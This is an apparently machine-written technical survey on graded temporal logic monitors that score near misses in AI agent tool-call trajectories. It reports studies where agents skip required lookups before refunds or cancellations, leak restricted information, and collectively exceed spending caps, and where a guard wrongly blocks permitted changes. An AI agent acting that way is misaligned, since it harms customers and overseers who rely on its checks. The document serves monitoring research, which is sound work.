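# Graded temporal logic monitors for measuring near misses in AI agent trajectories

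## Agent trajectories, rules over time and scores between pass and fail

A temporal logic monitor is a program that checks the record of a system's behaviour against a rule about time, which may require that something always holds, eventually happens, or happens before something else. Most such monitors return pass or fail. A graded monitor returns a number that is positive if the system kept the rule and negative if the system broke it. The size of the number shows how far the behaviour was from the border between the two. Engineers developed graded monitors for circuits and robots, and have more recently applied them to AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools to issue refunds, edit files or send email. Graded monitors are useful for agents because they can distinguish near misses, runs that caused no harm but came close to it, from uneventful runs. A pass-or-fail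 monitor often gives both the same result.

### From an agent's run to a trajectory

An agent works in a loop. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the agent into three parts: a language model, a tool runner that executes commands, and a runtime that carries text between them. The model reads its input and writes text. The runtime searches that text for a tool call, which is the name of a tool with its arguments, such as an order number and an amount. The tool runner executes the call, which may change something outside the model (such as a database of orders), and returns an output. The runtime then adds the call and its output to the model's input, and the model writes again.

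An agent's trajectory, or trace, is the recorded sequence of its messages, its tool calls with their arguments, and the results. While the run continues, the part recorded so far is called a prefix. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, point out that an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through the tool calls it leads to, so a record of the calls captures most of what can do irreversible damage.

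Rules with deadlines depend on what we choose to count as one step. Xiao and colleagues keep a full history of everything that crosses the interface, including incoming messages and tool results, and derive from it a shorter trace with one position per agent action. When a tool returns its result, the monitor adds the result to the record of the call instead of opening a new position, so "within five steps" means within five actions. In the full history, each call and each result has its own entry, so five steps might cover only two or three actions. The examples below count one step per agent action.

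A labeller, which is a program or another model, turns the raw text and data of each step into signals and atomic propositions that a monitor can check against a rule. A signal is a number at each step, such as the money spent so far. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at one step, such as "the agent issues a refund".

Many breaches are visible only in the sequence of calls, so a rule about a single call, though simpler, would miss them. Kamath and colleagues give an example from a retail benchmark whose policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. A customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number. The agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details, even though a second language model was screening its behaviour. Retail agents routinely look up orders, but this lookup was a breach because the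 agent had not yet confirmed the customer's identity.

### Four operators

Linear temporal logic is a language for such requirements. It adds a few operators about time to the usual "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). The table gives their meaning on a run that ends, following the formal definitions in De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The last row adds a step deadline to these definitions. A rule holds for the whole run if it holds at the first step.

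| Operator | Holds at step i if | A rule for an agent | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| always, G p | p holds at step i and at every later step | The agent never deletes a customer record | G ¬delete |
| eventually, F p | p holds at step i or at some later step | The agent sends a closing message | F close |
| until, p U q | q holds at some step j, no earlier than i, and p holds at every step from i up to the one before j | The agent issues no refund until it has confirmed the customer's identity | ¬refund U confirmed |
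| within k steps, F≤k p | p holds at step i or at one of the next k steps | After a failed payment, the agent tells the customer within 3 steps | G(failed → F≤3 told) |

The "until" formula p U q requires q to happen at some point, so an agent that issues no refund and never confirms anyone's identity breaks the rule in the third row, although it has done nothing wrong. The usual fix is to let the agent also keep the rule by never issuing a refund, which gives (¬refund U confirmed) ∨ G ¬refund, where ∨ means "or". Xiao and colleagues use a formula of this shape for "refund only after a policy check".

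Some formulas also change meaning when a run is finite. Logicians first defined the language on infinite runs, where G F p means that p happens infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite run the same formula means only that p holds at the last step. Someone who writes G F saved to make the agent save its work regularly therefore gets a rule that covers only the final step. The conditional form G(p → F q), "whenever p happens, q happens then or later", keeps a useful meaning on finite runs.

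### Kept, broken and undecided

A monitor that works during the run sees only a prefix of the trajectory, so it needs more than two verdicts. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart define three in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. A rule is broken if no continuation of the run can satisfy it, kept if every continuation satisfies it, and undecided otherwise. They argue that a two-valued answer is misleading because it cannot distinguish a rule that can no longer be broken from one that the system may still break.

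For example, the rule "no refund until the agent has confirmed the customer's identity" is undecided at the start. The rule is kept if the agent confirms the identity first and broken if a refund comes first, and nothing that happens later can change either outcome. Under this definition, a monitor can report a breach at the first step where the breach is certain.

Other rules can stay undecided until the session ends. "The agent never deletes a customer record" is broken as soon as the agent deletes one, but it cannot count as kept while the agent still has steps to take. "The agent sends a confirmation after each refund", with no deadline, stays undecided throughout the session, because a missing confirmation may still arrive and any new refund would need its own. Bauer and colleagues consider infinite continuations, which suits a server that runs indefinitely. For agents, whose sessions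 end, Xiao and colleagues consider finite continuations and add a final verdict at the end of the session. If a confirmation is still missing then, the rule is broken.

### The refund agent

The following example is constructed. A company's refund agent works under four rules:

- (A) total refunds never exceed $2,000;
- (B) the agent sends at most 60 requests a minute;
- (C) the agent logs each refund within 5 steps;
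- (D) the agent reads each order before refunding it.

Rules A and B each compare a signal with a limit. The signal for A is the running total of refunds, and the signal for B is the number of requests to the company's servers in the past minute. One tool call can send many requests, for example when a search pages through a long order history. Rules C and D concern events and apply to each order separately.

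In one 12-step run, the agent reads order 1 at step 1, refunds $900 on it at step 3 and logs that refund at step 4. At step 7 it refunds $1,040 on order 2, which it has never read, and it logs that refund at step 11. The remaining steps are searches and messages. The busiest minute has 52 requests. The customer was owed the $1,040, so nobody lost money.

| Rule | In symbols | After step 7 | At the end |
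|---|---|---|---|
| A | G(total ≤ 2000) | undecided | kept |
| B | G(requests in past minute ≤ 60) | undecided | kept |
| C | for every order o: G(refund(o) → F≤5 log(o)) | undecided | kept |
| D | for every order o: (¬refund(o) U read(o)) ∨ G ¬refund(o) | broken | broken |

Without the "(o)", rule D would require only that the agent read some order before the first refund. The agent did so at step 1, so the run would pass all four rules.

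The final column shows only that the agent kept three rules and broke one. Total refunds came to $1,940, so one more refund of $61 would have broken rule A, yet the verdict is the same as for a run that paid out $20. In its busiest minute, the agent could have made 8 more requests without exceeding the limit. Under rule C, it logged the first refund after one step and the second after four, one step before the deadline, but the column gives a single "kept" for both. An operator who saw that delay grow might want to know why before the next run.

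Rule D misleads in the other direction. The verdict "broken" is correct, because the agent paid without looking, but an agent that paid $1,040 to someone who was owed nothing would get the same verdict. Whether this run counts as a near miss depends on how the term is defined, since the agent broke a rule outright and caused no harm only because the customer's claim was good. A graded score is also harder to define for Rule D than for Rule A. Rule A's score can be measured in dollars, but there is no obvious way to measure how close an agent came to looking when it never looked.

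Real agents behave like this one. τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, scores an agent only by the final state of the database. Xiao and colleagues compared the successful runs with the written policies and found that OpenAI's o4-mini had acted before looking up the data usage in 46 percent of its successful telecom runs. Their results also show that counting broken rules can be a crude measure. They credited a model with a task only if it succeeded in all four tries without breaking a rule. Claude 3.7 scored zero in all three domains, mainly because 97 to 99 percent of its successful runs broke a rule against putting a message to the user and a tool call in the same turn. When that rule was left out, its scores rose to 59, 26 and 19 percent. A graded score would not fix this on its own, because it would measure how close an agent came to keeping a rule without accounting for how much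 the rule matters.

### Where graded scores came from

Pnueli (1977) introduced the operators "always" and "eventually" to computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Earlier work on program correctness mostly dealt with whether a program's final output was right, which does not suit an operating system because it ideally never halts. Pnueli wanted to state properties such as "the system eventually grants every request", written G(request → F grant). Rule C has the same form with a deadline added. Pnueli deliberately left deadlines out, treating whether a system responds in ten milliseconds or ten seconds as a separate kind of question. Later logics, such as metric temporal logic, attached time intervals to the operators.

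In *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004), Maler and Nickovic then introduced signal temporal logic, which combines timed operators with comparisons between a signal and a number. Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, gives a typical requirement: a signal must always stay between −6 and 6, and whenever a trigger rises, the signal must settle between −1 and 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. Rules A and B are easy to write in this language, but the verdict was still yes or no.

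A graded reading of such formulas shows how close a signal came to changing that verdict. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) describes two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One satisfies it comfortably, but the other "barely" does, and a little noise would make it fail. The paper defines a signal's robustness as the size of the disturbance it can take before its verdict changes. For a signal that satisfies the rule, this is its distance from the set of signals that break the rule, with the distance between two signals measured as the largest gap between them at any moment. In the refund example, the $60 left under rule A is a quantity of this kind.

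Closeness to breaking a rule can also be measured in time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a review of the robotics literature, separates robustness in a signal's value from robustness against events that come early or late. The one step to spare under rule C is a margin of the second kind. Robot engineers still use graded scores. For example, *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for evaluating robots, samples each signal once per time step and reports a score whose sign gives the verdict and whose size shows how close the robot was to the limit. This step-by-step version carries over most directly to an agent, because an agent's trajectory is already a sequence of separate steps.

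Most monitors for language model agents use the older form of temporal logic, in which a rule either passes or fails. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that 13 used temporal logic, more than used any other formal method. Only two of the 13 have signal temporal logic in their names, and both translate English into formulas rather than monitor an agent. Monitors that check tool calls typically either permit or refuse them. With a refund limit of $42, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues built refuses a $50 refund and would refuse a $5,000 one in the same way. Some agent monitors do produce numbers, such as an estimated probability of a future violation or a language model's rating of the run, but these are predictions and judgements, not measured distances to a limit.

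No published study appears to have applied the full graded semantics to a language model agent's tool calls. The closest is *Confidence over Time* (2026), which computes robustness scores from a language model's confidence at each step of its reasoning. A high score means that the confidence followed a specified pattern over time. Most of the evidence on how graded scores behave therefore comes from machines with physical signals, and whether it transfers to agents is an open question.

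## Deciding what counts as a near miss

Researchers use "near miss", and related terms such as "latent failure" and "point of no return", for several different things. These can give different answers about the same run, so anyone building a monitor has to choose between them before computing a score. There are at least five senses:

- skipped check: the agent left out a check that the rules required, and the outcome was right anyway;
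- lost safeguard: a constraint or a protective piece of information dropped out of the run, and nothing has yet acted on the loss;
- caught attempt: the agent attempted a bad step, and a later barrier stopped it;
- approached limit: a signal came close to its limit without crossing it;
- likely violation: at some point a violation was probable, whatever happened afterwards.

The constructed refund run, in which the agent paid $1,040 on an order it had never read, shows how far they disagree.

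| Sense | Does the refund run contain one? | Does a margin measure it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped check | Yes, at step 7 | No, since "never read the order" has no obvious unit of distance |
| Lost safeguard | Arguably, from step 7 to step 10 | Only if the labeller records the state of the safeguard as a number |
| Caught attempt | No, nothing blocked a call | No, executed steps do not show it |
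| Approached limit | Yes, $60 below the cap | Yes |
| Likely violation | One run cannot settle it | No, this is a probability |

Whether the lost safeguard counts as a near miss is arguable, because it depends on what the log is for. Between steps 7 and 10, anyone checking the log for the agent's total payout would have seen $900 instead of $1,940. Rule C allows a gap of up to five steps, so the agent followed the rule even while the protection was weaker. The log entry at step 11 closed the gap. A lost safeguard is therefore a property of a trajectory prefix, and later steps can either restore the safeguard or lead to harm.

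A caught attempt depends on both the agent and the barriers around it. Suppose a guard had refused the refund at step 7 because the agent had not read the order. The run would then contain a caught attempt instead of an executed refund without a read, and the total would have stopped at $900, well below the cap. A monitor could still calculate the margin the refund would have left, but only if the trajectory records the arguments of refused calls.

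Even when an agent approaches a limit and the margin is the natural measure, someone has to decide how small a margin counts as near. The $60 margin is 3 percent of the cap, and the 8 spare requests in the busiest minute are 13 percent of the request limit. It is not clear that the two belong on one scale.

### Likely violations need other runs

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) estimated how likely a violation was at each point of a run. They collected 357 trajectories of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. At each step they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had accessed so far, the most powerful type of tool it had used, and how reversible its actions were. They used fixed rules to assign each combination to one of five levels, from "safe" to "violated". They then used how often agents moved between levels to estimate, for each level, the probability of a violation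 within the next five steps. A level is a "point of no return" if that probability exceeds 0.85.

The results depended heavily on the task. In communication tasks, such as writing to clients, the probability was 85.1 percent from the "mild" level and 96.9 percent from the higher "elevated" level. In system administration and debugging, it stayed below 5 percent from every level.

By this definition, though, a near miss would be a run that passed a point of no return and ended without a violation, and the data contain none. Only the communication tasks had such points, and all 100 communication runs ended in a violation. The high probabilities may therefore reflect the type of task more than the level the agent had reached. Some of the violations may also have been harmless, because the labeller checked which tool the agent used and could not detect whether the agent had removed private data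 from an email before sending it.

In the refund example too, the same margin can go with different probabilities of a breach. With $1,940 paid out, the margin is $60. A breach of the cap is likely if most sessions involve four or five refunds, but unlikely if sessions almost always end after two.

### A skipped check is a broken rule

The skipped check at step 7 is a near miss in the sense that the agent broke a process rule (rule D, read before refunding) but the outcome was harmless. An ordinary temporal logic formula can express this rule, so detecting the violation requires no new methods.

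A monitor can detect a broken rule before anyone knows whether it led to a loss. It can report the broken rule at step 7, but whether the refund was a near miss or a loss depends on whether the customer's claim was valid, which the company may learn weeks later or never. Benchmarks avoid this problem because they come with a correct final state.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) used such a benchmark to measure how often agents skip checks without changing the outcome. In one example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation and says they booked it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but some agents cancelled without looking up the booking date. If the customer's claim is true, the database ends up the same as it would have after a proper check, so a benchmark that compares final states counts the run as a success.

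Their method builds on ToolGuard, an earlier system in which language models turn a written policy into short Python programs called guards. Each guard belongs to a tool that changes something, such as the cancellation tool, and looks up the facts it needs to decide whether a call is allowed. ToolGuard normally runs the guards before each call and blocks violations. Rabinovich and colleagues instead replayed them on finished trajectories:

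1. Find a call that changes the database, such as a cancellation.
2. Run the guard for that tool with the same arguments.
3. When the guard tries to look up a fact, search the earlier part of the trajectory for that lookup, or for another lookup that would have supplied the same fact.
4. If there is none, flag the call as a near miss.

The third step matters because agents can often learn the same fact in several ways. For example, a flight's availability appears both in a status lookup and in a search for direct flights. If c is the call and r₁ to rₖ are the lookups that could each supply the fact, the rule is (¬c U (r₁ ∨ … ∨ rₖ)) ∨ G ¬c. This is rule D with alternative lookups, and each fact the guard needs gets its own formula. The rule has two gaps. It accepts a lookup of any age, and it does not check whether the agent took the result into account.

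### How good the detector was

To check the method, one of the researchers read about 400 runs by two agents, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2.5, and marked the near misses by hand. The rate was 7 percent for each agent. The researchers then compared several ways of searching the trajectory. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human labels exactly. Search code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but 59 to 65 percent of its alarms were false, which raised the measured rates to 17 and 20 percent. Asking a language model to search the trajectory directly gave results in between.

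The perfect score is encouraging, but it rests on roughly 28 near misses, one annotator who was also an author, and runs the researchers also used to choose the best method. The failure of the other search code is at least as informative, because both programs implemented the same definition, yet one reported more than twice as many near misses as the other.

### Results for six models

The main experiment used the airline part of τ²-verified, a corrected version of τ²-bench. Six models each attempted 50 tasks four times, making 200 runs per model.

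| Model | Runs that failed | Near misses as a share of all runs | Near misses as a share of runs with a state-changing call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 48.0% | 8.5% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9% | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.5% | 7.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 39.9% | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 61.1% | 6.1% | 8.4% |

The headline finding of 8 to 17 percent comes from the last column. The narrower denominator makes sense because an agent that changes nothing cannot skip a check before a change.

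Rabinovich and colleagues describe this range as a rate among successfully completed runs, but the numbers for Qwen2.5-72b do not fit that description. The model failed 61 percent of its runs, which leaves about 78 successes, yet the denominator for its rate is 144 runs. The denominator must therefore include failures, although only a successful run can count as a near miss. Among successful runs alone, Qwen's rate would be at least 15 percent instead of 8.4, and the model would no longer look like the most careful of the six. The researchers also advise caution about Qwen's reported rate, because the model made many changes that the tasks did not require.

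Agents most often skipped checks when changing the flights on a reservation, and the check they most often skipped was looking up the flight's status. The researchers had added that lookup and one other because the original benchmark lacked them. In other cases, agents charged or refunded the payment method on the original reservation without checking that it was still in the customer's account.

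Across the six models, near misses showed no clear relationship with outright policy violations. GPT-5 chat had the lowest violation rate, 12 percent, and the highest near-miss rate. Six models are too few to establish much, but the result gives reason not to assume that near misses of this kind predict harm. The method covers only rules about tools that change something, so it cannot detect when an agent reveals private information or fails to ask the customer for confirmation.

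### How the count changes the rate

Two later papers applied the same idea to individual calls. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, tested a second language model that reads the whole conversation before each state-changing call and either passes the call or blocks it with advice on what to do next. They measured the share of executed state-changing calls for which the agent had skipped a required lookup, on the 26 airline tasks that require a change:

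| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 33.8% | 38.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 35.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% | 22.2% | 15.9% |

These figures exclude blocked calls. Otherwise, a guard would get a worse score for correctly stopping an unchecked cancellation. Counting every recorded call would also treat the two systems differently, because PolicyGuard deletes a blocked call from the trajectory while ToolGuard leaves it there with an error message. Kang and colleagues therefore count all the calls the agent attempted separately from those it executed.

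The near-miss rate went up with ToolGuard, which makes agents appear less careful. The researchers suggest that blocked agents retry with new arguments without doing the missing lookup, but two other facts in the paper complicate that reading. ToolGuard's guards do their own lookups, which never appear in the trajectory, so a search of the trajectory can count a check as skipped even though the guard made it. ToolGuard also blocked so many calls that GPT 5.4 executed only 60 state-changing calls over all 50 tasks, compared with 146 without a guard. If nearly all of those calls were in the 26 tasks in the table, the number of near misses fell from about 49 to about 23 even though the rate rose.

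Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) then built PolicyGuide, a system that guides the agent through a graph of the required steps. In *POLICYGUIDE*, they counted only calls in runs that passed, and took the required lookups from a fixed set of ToolGuard guards. For GPT 5.4 on the airline tasks, the near-miss rate was 25.4 percent with no guard, 32.5 percent with PolicyGuard and 15.6 percent with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuard increased near misses here, after reducing them in the earlier paper. The two papers report identical success rates for each of the four trials, so they appear to use the same runs, and the agents' behaviour probably did not change. The reversal seems to come from a change in the denominator, the list of required lookups, or both.

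The rates were 47.6, 47.3 and 34.7 percent on retail tasks and zero for all three systems on telecom tasks. Kang and colleagues attribute the zeros to the measure, not to the agents. Telecom rules mostly concern what the customer has said and the order in which the customer changes phone settings, and a search for missing lookups cannot detect mistakes in either. When two of the researchers wrote a separate checklist for the order of steps, only 28 of the 79 successful telecom runs without a guard satisfied it.

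That checklist gives another example of a denominator changing the ranking, because a rate among successes favors an agent that rarely succeeds but follows the full procedure when it does. One variant of PolicyGuide only put the graph in the agent's instructions. It followed the full procedure in 63 of its 78 successful runs (81 percent), while the complete system did so in 90 of 142 (63 percent). As a share of all 160 runs, the complete system led by 56 percent to 39 percent.

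A measure also needs a rule for runs that nobody can classify. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only executed violations, as the PolicyGuard paper does. It keeps a run with an unresolved judgement in the denominator only if a violation has already been found in that run. This could raise the measured violation rate if unresolved runs are common and mostly harmless, so it helps that the paper separately tracks how many runs it could assess.

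### Attempts that a later step caught

Because the rate leaves out blocked calls, caught attempts need a separate count. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a simulated company where several agents share the work. A customer wants an 18 percent discount on a renewal. In a meeting, a finance manager leans towards agreeing, but the committee that must approve the discount has never heard of the request. Agents then summarise the meeting, update the customer's record and the sales forecast, and draft an email, and a sales agent decides whether to send it. The researchers ran this scenario 150 times with ten models under five sets of conditions. A separate language model compared each document with the facts and had to quote the words it relied on.

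The first summary dropped the manager's hedge in 137 of the 146 runs where the judge could assess it. This is a clear case of a lost safeguard, because the hedge would have stopped a later agent from mistaking an opinion for an approval, and nobody had yet acted on the difference. The paper counts 96 runs with a signal of drift, which it defines as incorrect information appearing during a handoff. A missing hedge alone evidently does not qualify, since 137 is more than 96. The error did not reach the customer in 60 of the runs with drift, which is 62.5 percent of those runs and 40 percent of all 150. The interceptions occurred at the sales agent's decision about sending in 35 runs, the email draft in 16, the final email in 7 and the customer's record in 2. The customer received a wrong email in 38 runs.

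An email that stays unsent for any reason counts as an interception, because it cannot mislead the customer. An interception therefore does not show that any agent noticed the error. When the researchers removed the time pressure, wrong emails fell from 9 in 30 runs to 5, but some of this apparent gain in safety came from agents sending fewer emails. Unsent emails rose from 9 to 17, and correct emails fell from 12 to 8.

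The rate also depends on where the barriers are. In another simulated workflow, an assistant asked a specialist agent for information that the employee it was helping was only partly entitled to see. The specialist disclosed restricted information in 73 of 90 runs, and the assistant passed it on in 70 of those 73, stopping only 3 disclosures, or about 4 percent. A company that tracked only caught attempts would record many near misses in the discount workflow and almost none in this one, although this one leaked far more.

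Counting blocked calls can also overstate the number of caught attempts, because a block counts as one only if the blocked step was bad. With GPT 5.4 as the agent, PolicyGuard blocked 109 of 247 attempted changes, but 95 of those blocks came on tasks where the agent was supposed to make a change. Some of these blocks caught a missing step, and others may have been mistakes. In one audited case with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the guard refused a change because the customer had agreed in a full sentence instead of the single word "yes".

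Some barriers are not meant as safeguards. Kang and colleagues describe a call that PolicyGuard passed because the agent said a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. The airline's system then rejected the payment for lack of funds. The database did not change, the task received full marks, and a count of the guard's blocks would not have included the event.

### Choosing a sense, a unit and a denominator

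These results suggest a procedure for settling the definition before measuring anything.

1. Start from the decision that the number will inform. To find out whether an agent does its checks, count skipped checks. To find out whether the barriers work, count caught attempts together with the errors that got through. To see how much room is left under a cap, use approached limits, which a margin measures directly. To decide whether to interrupt a run, look for lost safeguards or likely violations.

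2. Write the definition as a condition on the trajectory, and include the outcome if the sense needs one. For a skipped check, say which lookups are equivalent, how recent a lookup must be, and whether a lookup by a guard counts.

3. Choose a unit that matches the harm. In a third workflow, Ma and colleagues gave five service agents a shared cap of $40 in compensation per customer per quarter, and let each agent pay up to $20 without approval. In 47 of 60 runs, the agents together exceeded the cap although every payment was within the individual limit. A monitor that followed one agent at a time would have found nothing wrong, so the signal has to be the total per customer.

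4. Take as the denominator the cases in which a near miss could have happened. For skipped checks before a change, these are the executed changes, or the runs that contain one. If the numerator includes only successful runs, the denominator should too, and the success rate belongs beside the result.

5. Decide in advance what to do with blocked calls, calls that returned errors and cases that nobody could classify. Ma and colleagues do not count an unassessed case as a zero. Publish the counts as well as the percentages, so that a reader can tell a drop in near misses from a change in activity.

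6. Have people label a sample of runs, including runs where the detector found nothing, and use more than one annotator. Keep the runs used to choose a detector separate from those used to test it.

Suppose we want to know whether the refund agent reads orders before paying. A near miss then means a skipped check, the unit is an executed refund, and the denominator is all executed refunds, so the trajectory has one near miss in two refunds. Counting by run instead gives one in one run, and counting by step gives one in twelve steps.

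## Computing the margin when the rule is about a quantity

A margin directly measures only one of the five senses of "near miss", an approached limit. This sense applies to rules about a quantity, such as rule A (total refunds never exceed $2,000) and rule B (at most 60 requests a minute). To compute the margin, a monitor takes the distance between the signal and its limit at each step, then combines those distances into one number for the run. The next section covers rules C and D, which concern events that either happen or do not.

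### From single comparisons to a whole rule

The method, called robustness semantics, computes a margin for each part of a formula at every step, starting with the simplest parts. Below, ρ(p, i) is the margin of formula p at step i, and xᵢ is the value of signal x at that step.

| Formula | Margin at step i |
|---|---|
| x ≤ c | c − xᵢ |
| x ≥ c | xᵢ − c |
| not: ¬p | −ρ(p, i) |
| and: p ∧ q | the smaller of ρ(p, i) and ρ(q, i) |
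| or: p ∨ q | the larger of ρ(p, i) and ρ(q, i) |
| always: G p | the smallest ρ(p, j) over all steps j from i to the end |
| eventually: F p | the largest ρ(p, j) over all steps j from i to the end |
| within k steps: F≤k p | the largest ρ(p, j) over the steps j from i to i + k |
| until: p U q | the largest value, over all steps j from i to the end, of min(ρ(q, j), ρ(p, i), …, ρ(p, j − 1)) |

The margin for the whole run is the rule's margin at step 1. "Always" takes the minimum margin over the steps it covers because one bad step breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the maximum because one good step satisfies it. "If p then q" means the same as ¬p ∨ q, so its margin is the larger of −ρ(p, i) and ρ(q, i).

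"Until" combines the two ideas. Each step j is a candidate for the moment when q comes true. A candidate's margin is the smallest of q's margin at step j and p's margins at all the steps before it, and the formula takes the best candidate. Suppose, as a constructed example, that an agent must keep total refunds at or below $1,000 (p) until it has verified receipts worth at least $1,500 (q):

| Step | Total refunds | Verified receipts | Margin of p | Margin of q | Candidate's margin |
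|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $900 | 1,000 | −600 | −600 |
| 2 | $900 | $900 | 100 | −600 | −600 |
| 3 | $1,940 | $1,940 | −940 | 440 | 100 |

The margin is $100, the room the agent had left at step 2. The total at step 3 does not affect the margin because the receipts passed $1,500 at that step. However, *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) defines "until" so that p must also hold at step j, and under that definition the same run breaks the rule with a margin of −$600. Anyone using a software library should check which definition it implements.

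Definitions also differ in how they score a basic comparison. Fainekos and Pappas choose a distance measure and use the distance from the signal's current value to the nearest value that would change whether the comparison holds. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, write the comparison as f(x) ≥ 0 and use the value of f. The two scores agree for a single signal with a plain limit, as in rules A and B, but they can differ when a comparison involves several signals. Suppose refunds plus store credits may not exceed $2,000 and currently total $1,940. Donzé and Maler's version gives 60, while Fainekos and Pappas's version, with ordinary straight-line distance, gives about 42 because the nearest point on the limit adds $30 to each signal.

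### What the sign and size of a margin guarantee

Fainekos and Pappas prove that the sign of a nonzero margin always agrees with the verdict, a property called soundness.

A rule with a margin of zero may have been kept or broken. If refunds total exactly $2,000, the rule "at most $2,000" is kept and the rule "less than $2,000" is broken, but both have a margin of zero. Donzé and Maler treat zero as satisfying the comparison f(x) ≥ 0. This works for the comparison alone but fails with negation, because when p has a margin of zero, so does ¬p, and both would count as true. Agents may hit a limit exactly fairly often, since they make whole numbers of requests and handle round sums of money, so a monitor should compute the yes-or-no verdict separately and report it with the margin.

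Fainekos and Pappas prove that the size of the margin never exceeds the signal's true robustness, which is its distance from the signals with the opposite verdict. A margin of 60 therefore guarantees that every signal that stays less than 60 away from the recorded one gets the same verdict. True robustness is hard to compute directly because it involves the set of all possible signals, but the recursion in the table, which gives the margin, is much easier to compute.

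The recursive margin can be smaller than the true distance because of how it handles "or". To break "p or q", a disturbance has to break both parts at once. The recursion finds the disturbance needed to break each part alone and takes the larger, but breaking both together may take more. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 and the rule requires that at every step its value lies between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal would have to move by 2 to break the rule. But 0 is 1 away from the nearest edge of each range, so the recursion returns 1.

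Equivalent formulas can therefore have different margins. If we rewrite the same rule as "the value always lies between −2 and 2", the recursion returns 2. In a more extreme example from the same paper, no signal can break the rule "x is at least 0 or at most 0", yet a signal at 0 gets a margin of zero. When a rule was kept, the computed margin can be too small but not too large, so a monitor may report a near miss where there was plenty of room.

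Rules A and B avoid this problem. Fainekos and Pappas show that the recursion gives the exact distance for any kept rule that uses only "and" and "always", with "not" applied only to basic comparisons.

The guarantee applies to the signal in the formula, which may not be the quantity that someone has in mind. Rule A's signal is the running total, so the $60 margin is how far the total could move, not how much error each refund could tolerate. If each of the agent's two refunds had been $35 larger, the final total would have been $70 higher and the agent would have broken the rule, although neither refund would have changed by as much as $60.

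### Units decide which rule looks closest to breaking

In the refund run, the amount left under the cap falls from $2,000 to $1,100 at step 3 and to $60 at step 7, so rule A's margin is the minimum, $60. Rule B's margin is 8 requests, the number left under its limit in the busiest minute.

To score the two rules together, we would write A ∧ B and take the smaller margin. This compares dollars with requests, so the rule that looks closer to breaking depends on the units. Here the smaller margin is 8, which belongs to rule B. If the company recorded refunds in thousands of dollars, rule A's margin would be 0.06, and rule A would look closer for the same run.

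One solution is to divide each margin by its rule's limit, which gives 0.03 for rule A and 0.13 for rule B, so the minimum now comes from rule A. This is the same as writing rule A as 1 − total/2,000 ≥ 0. No such rescaling changes the verdict on either rule, so soundness does not determine which scale to use.

Another solution is to divide the margin by the range of values that the signal can take. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) in effect do this in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, where they rescale every signal to run from −1 to 1 and take half the difference from the limit. This puts margins on the same scale, but someone still has to choose the range. If refunds can total up to $4,000 and requests can reach 120 a minute, rule A's margin is 0.015 and rule B's is 0.067, so rule A is closest. If requests can reach 600 a minute,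 rule B's margin falls to 0.013 and rule B is closest.

For near misses, it may be more useful to divide the margin by the size of one ordinary action, which gives the number of further actions that would fit within the limit. The two refunds averaged $970, so the $60 margin is about 6 percent of a refund, and another refund of ordinary size would break rule A. If a typical tool call sends four requests, rule B had room for two more calls in its busiest minute. On this scale, rule A clearly came closer to being broken. The result depends on what counts as ordinary, which can change as the agent's work changes.

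A monitor can also avoid the problem by reporting each rule's margin in its own units. A common scale is necessary only for ranking different rules or combining them into one score.

### What the minimum leaves out

The minimum keeps only the worst step. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) describes two resulting problems, masking and locality. Masking means that the parts of a formula that do not set the minimum or maximum have no effect on the score. Locality means that the signal's value at a single moment determines the whole score.

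"Eventually" has the same weakness, because it keeps only the margin of the best step. Donzé and Maler compare three signals under a rule that the signal must become positive at some point in a time window. One is positive for much of the window, one has a brief spike, and one becomes positive just before the window ends. All three reach the same peak, so they have the same margin.

Three constructed runs of 12 steps under rule B illustrate how the proposed remedies behave under "always". In the first, the number of requests in the past minute is 52 at one step and 20 at the other eleven. In the second, it is 52 at every step. In the third, it is 61 at one step, which breaks the rule, and 20 at the other eleven.

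| Score for "always" | Brief peak at 52 | Constantly at 52 | Brief breach at 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 8 | 8 | −1 |
| Average | 37.3 | 8 | 36.6 |
| Smooth minimum (k = 1) | 8.0 | 5.5 | −1.0 |
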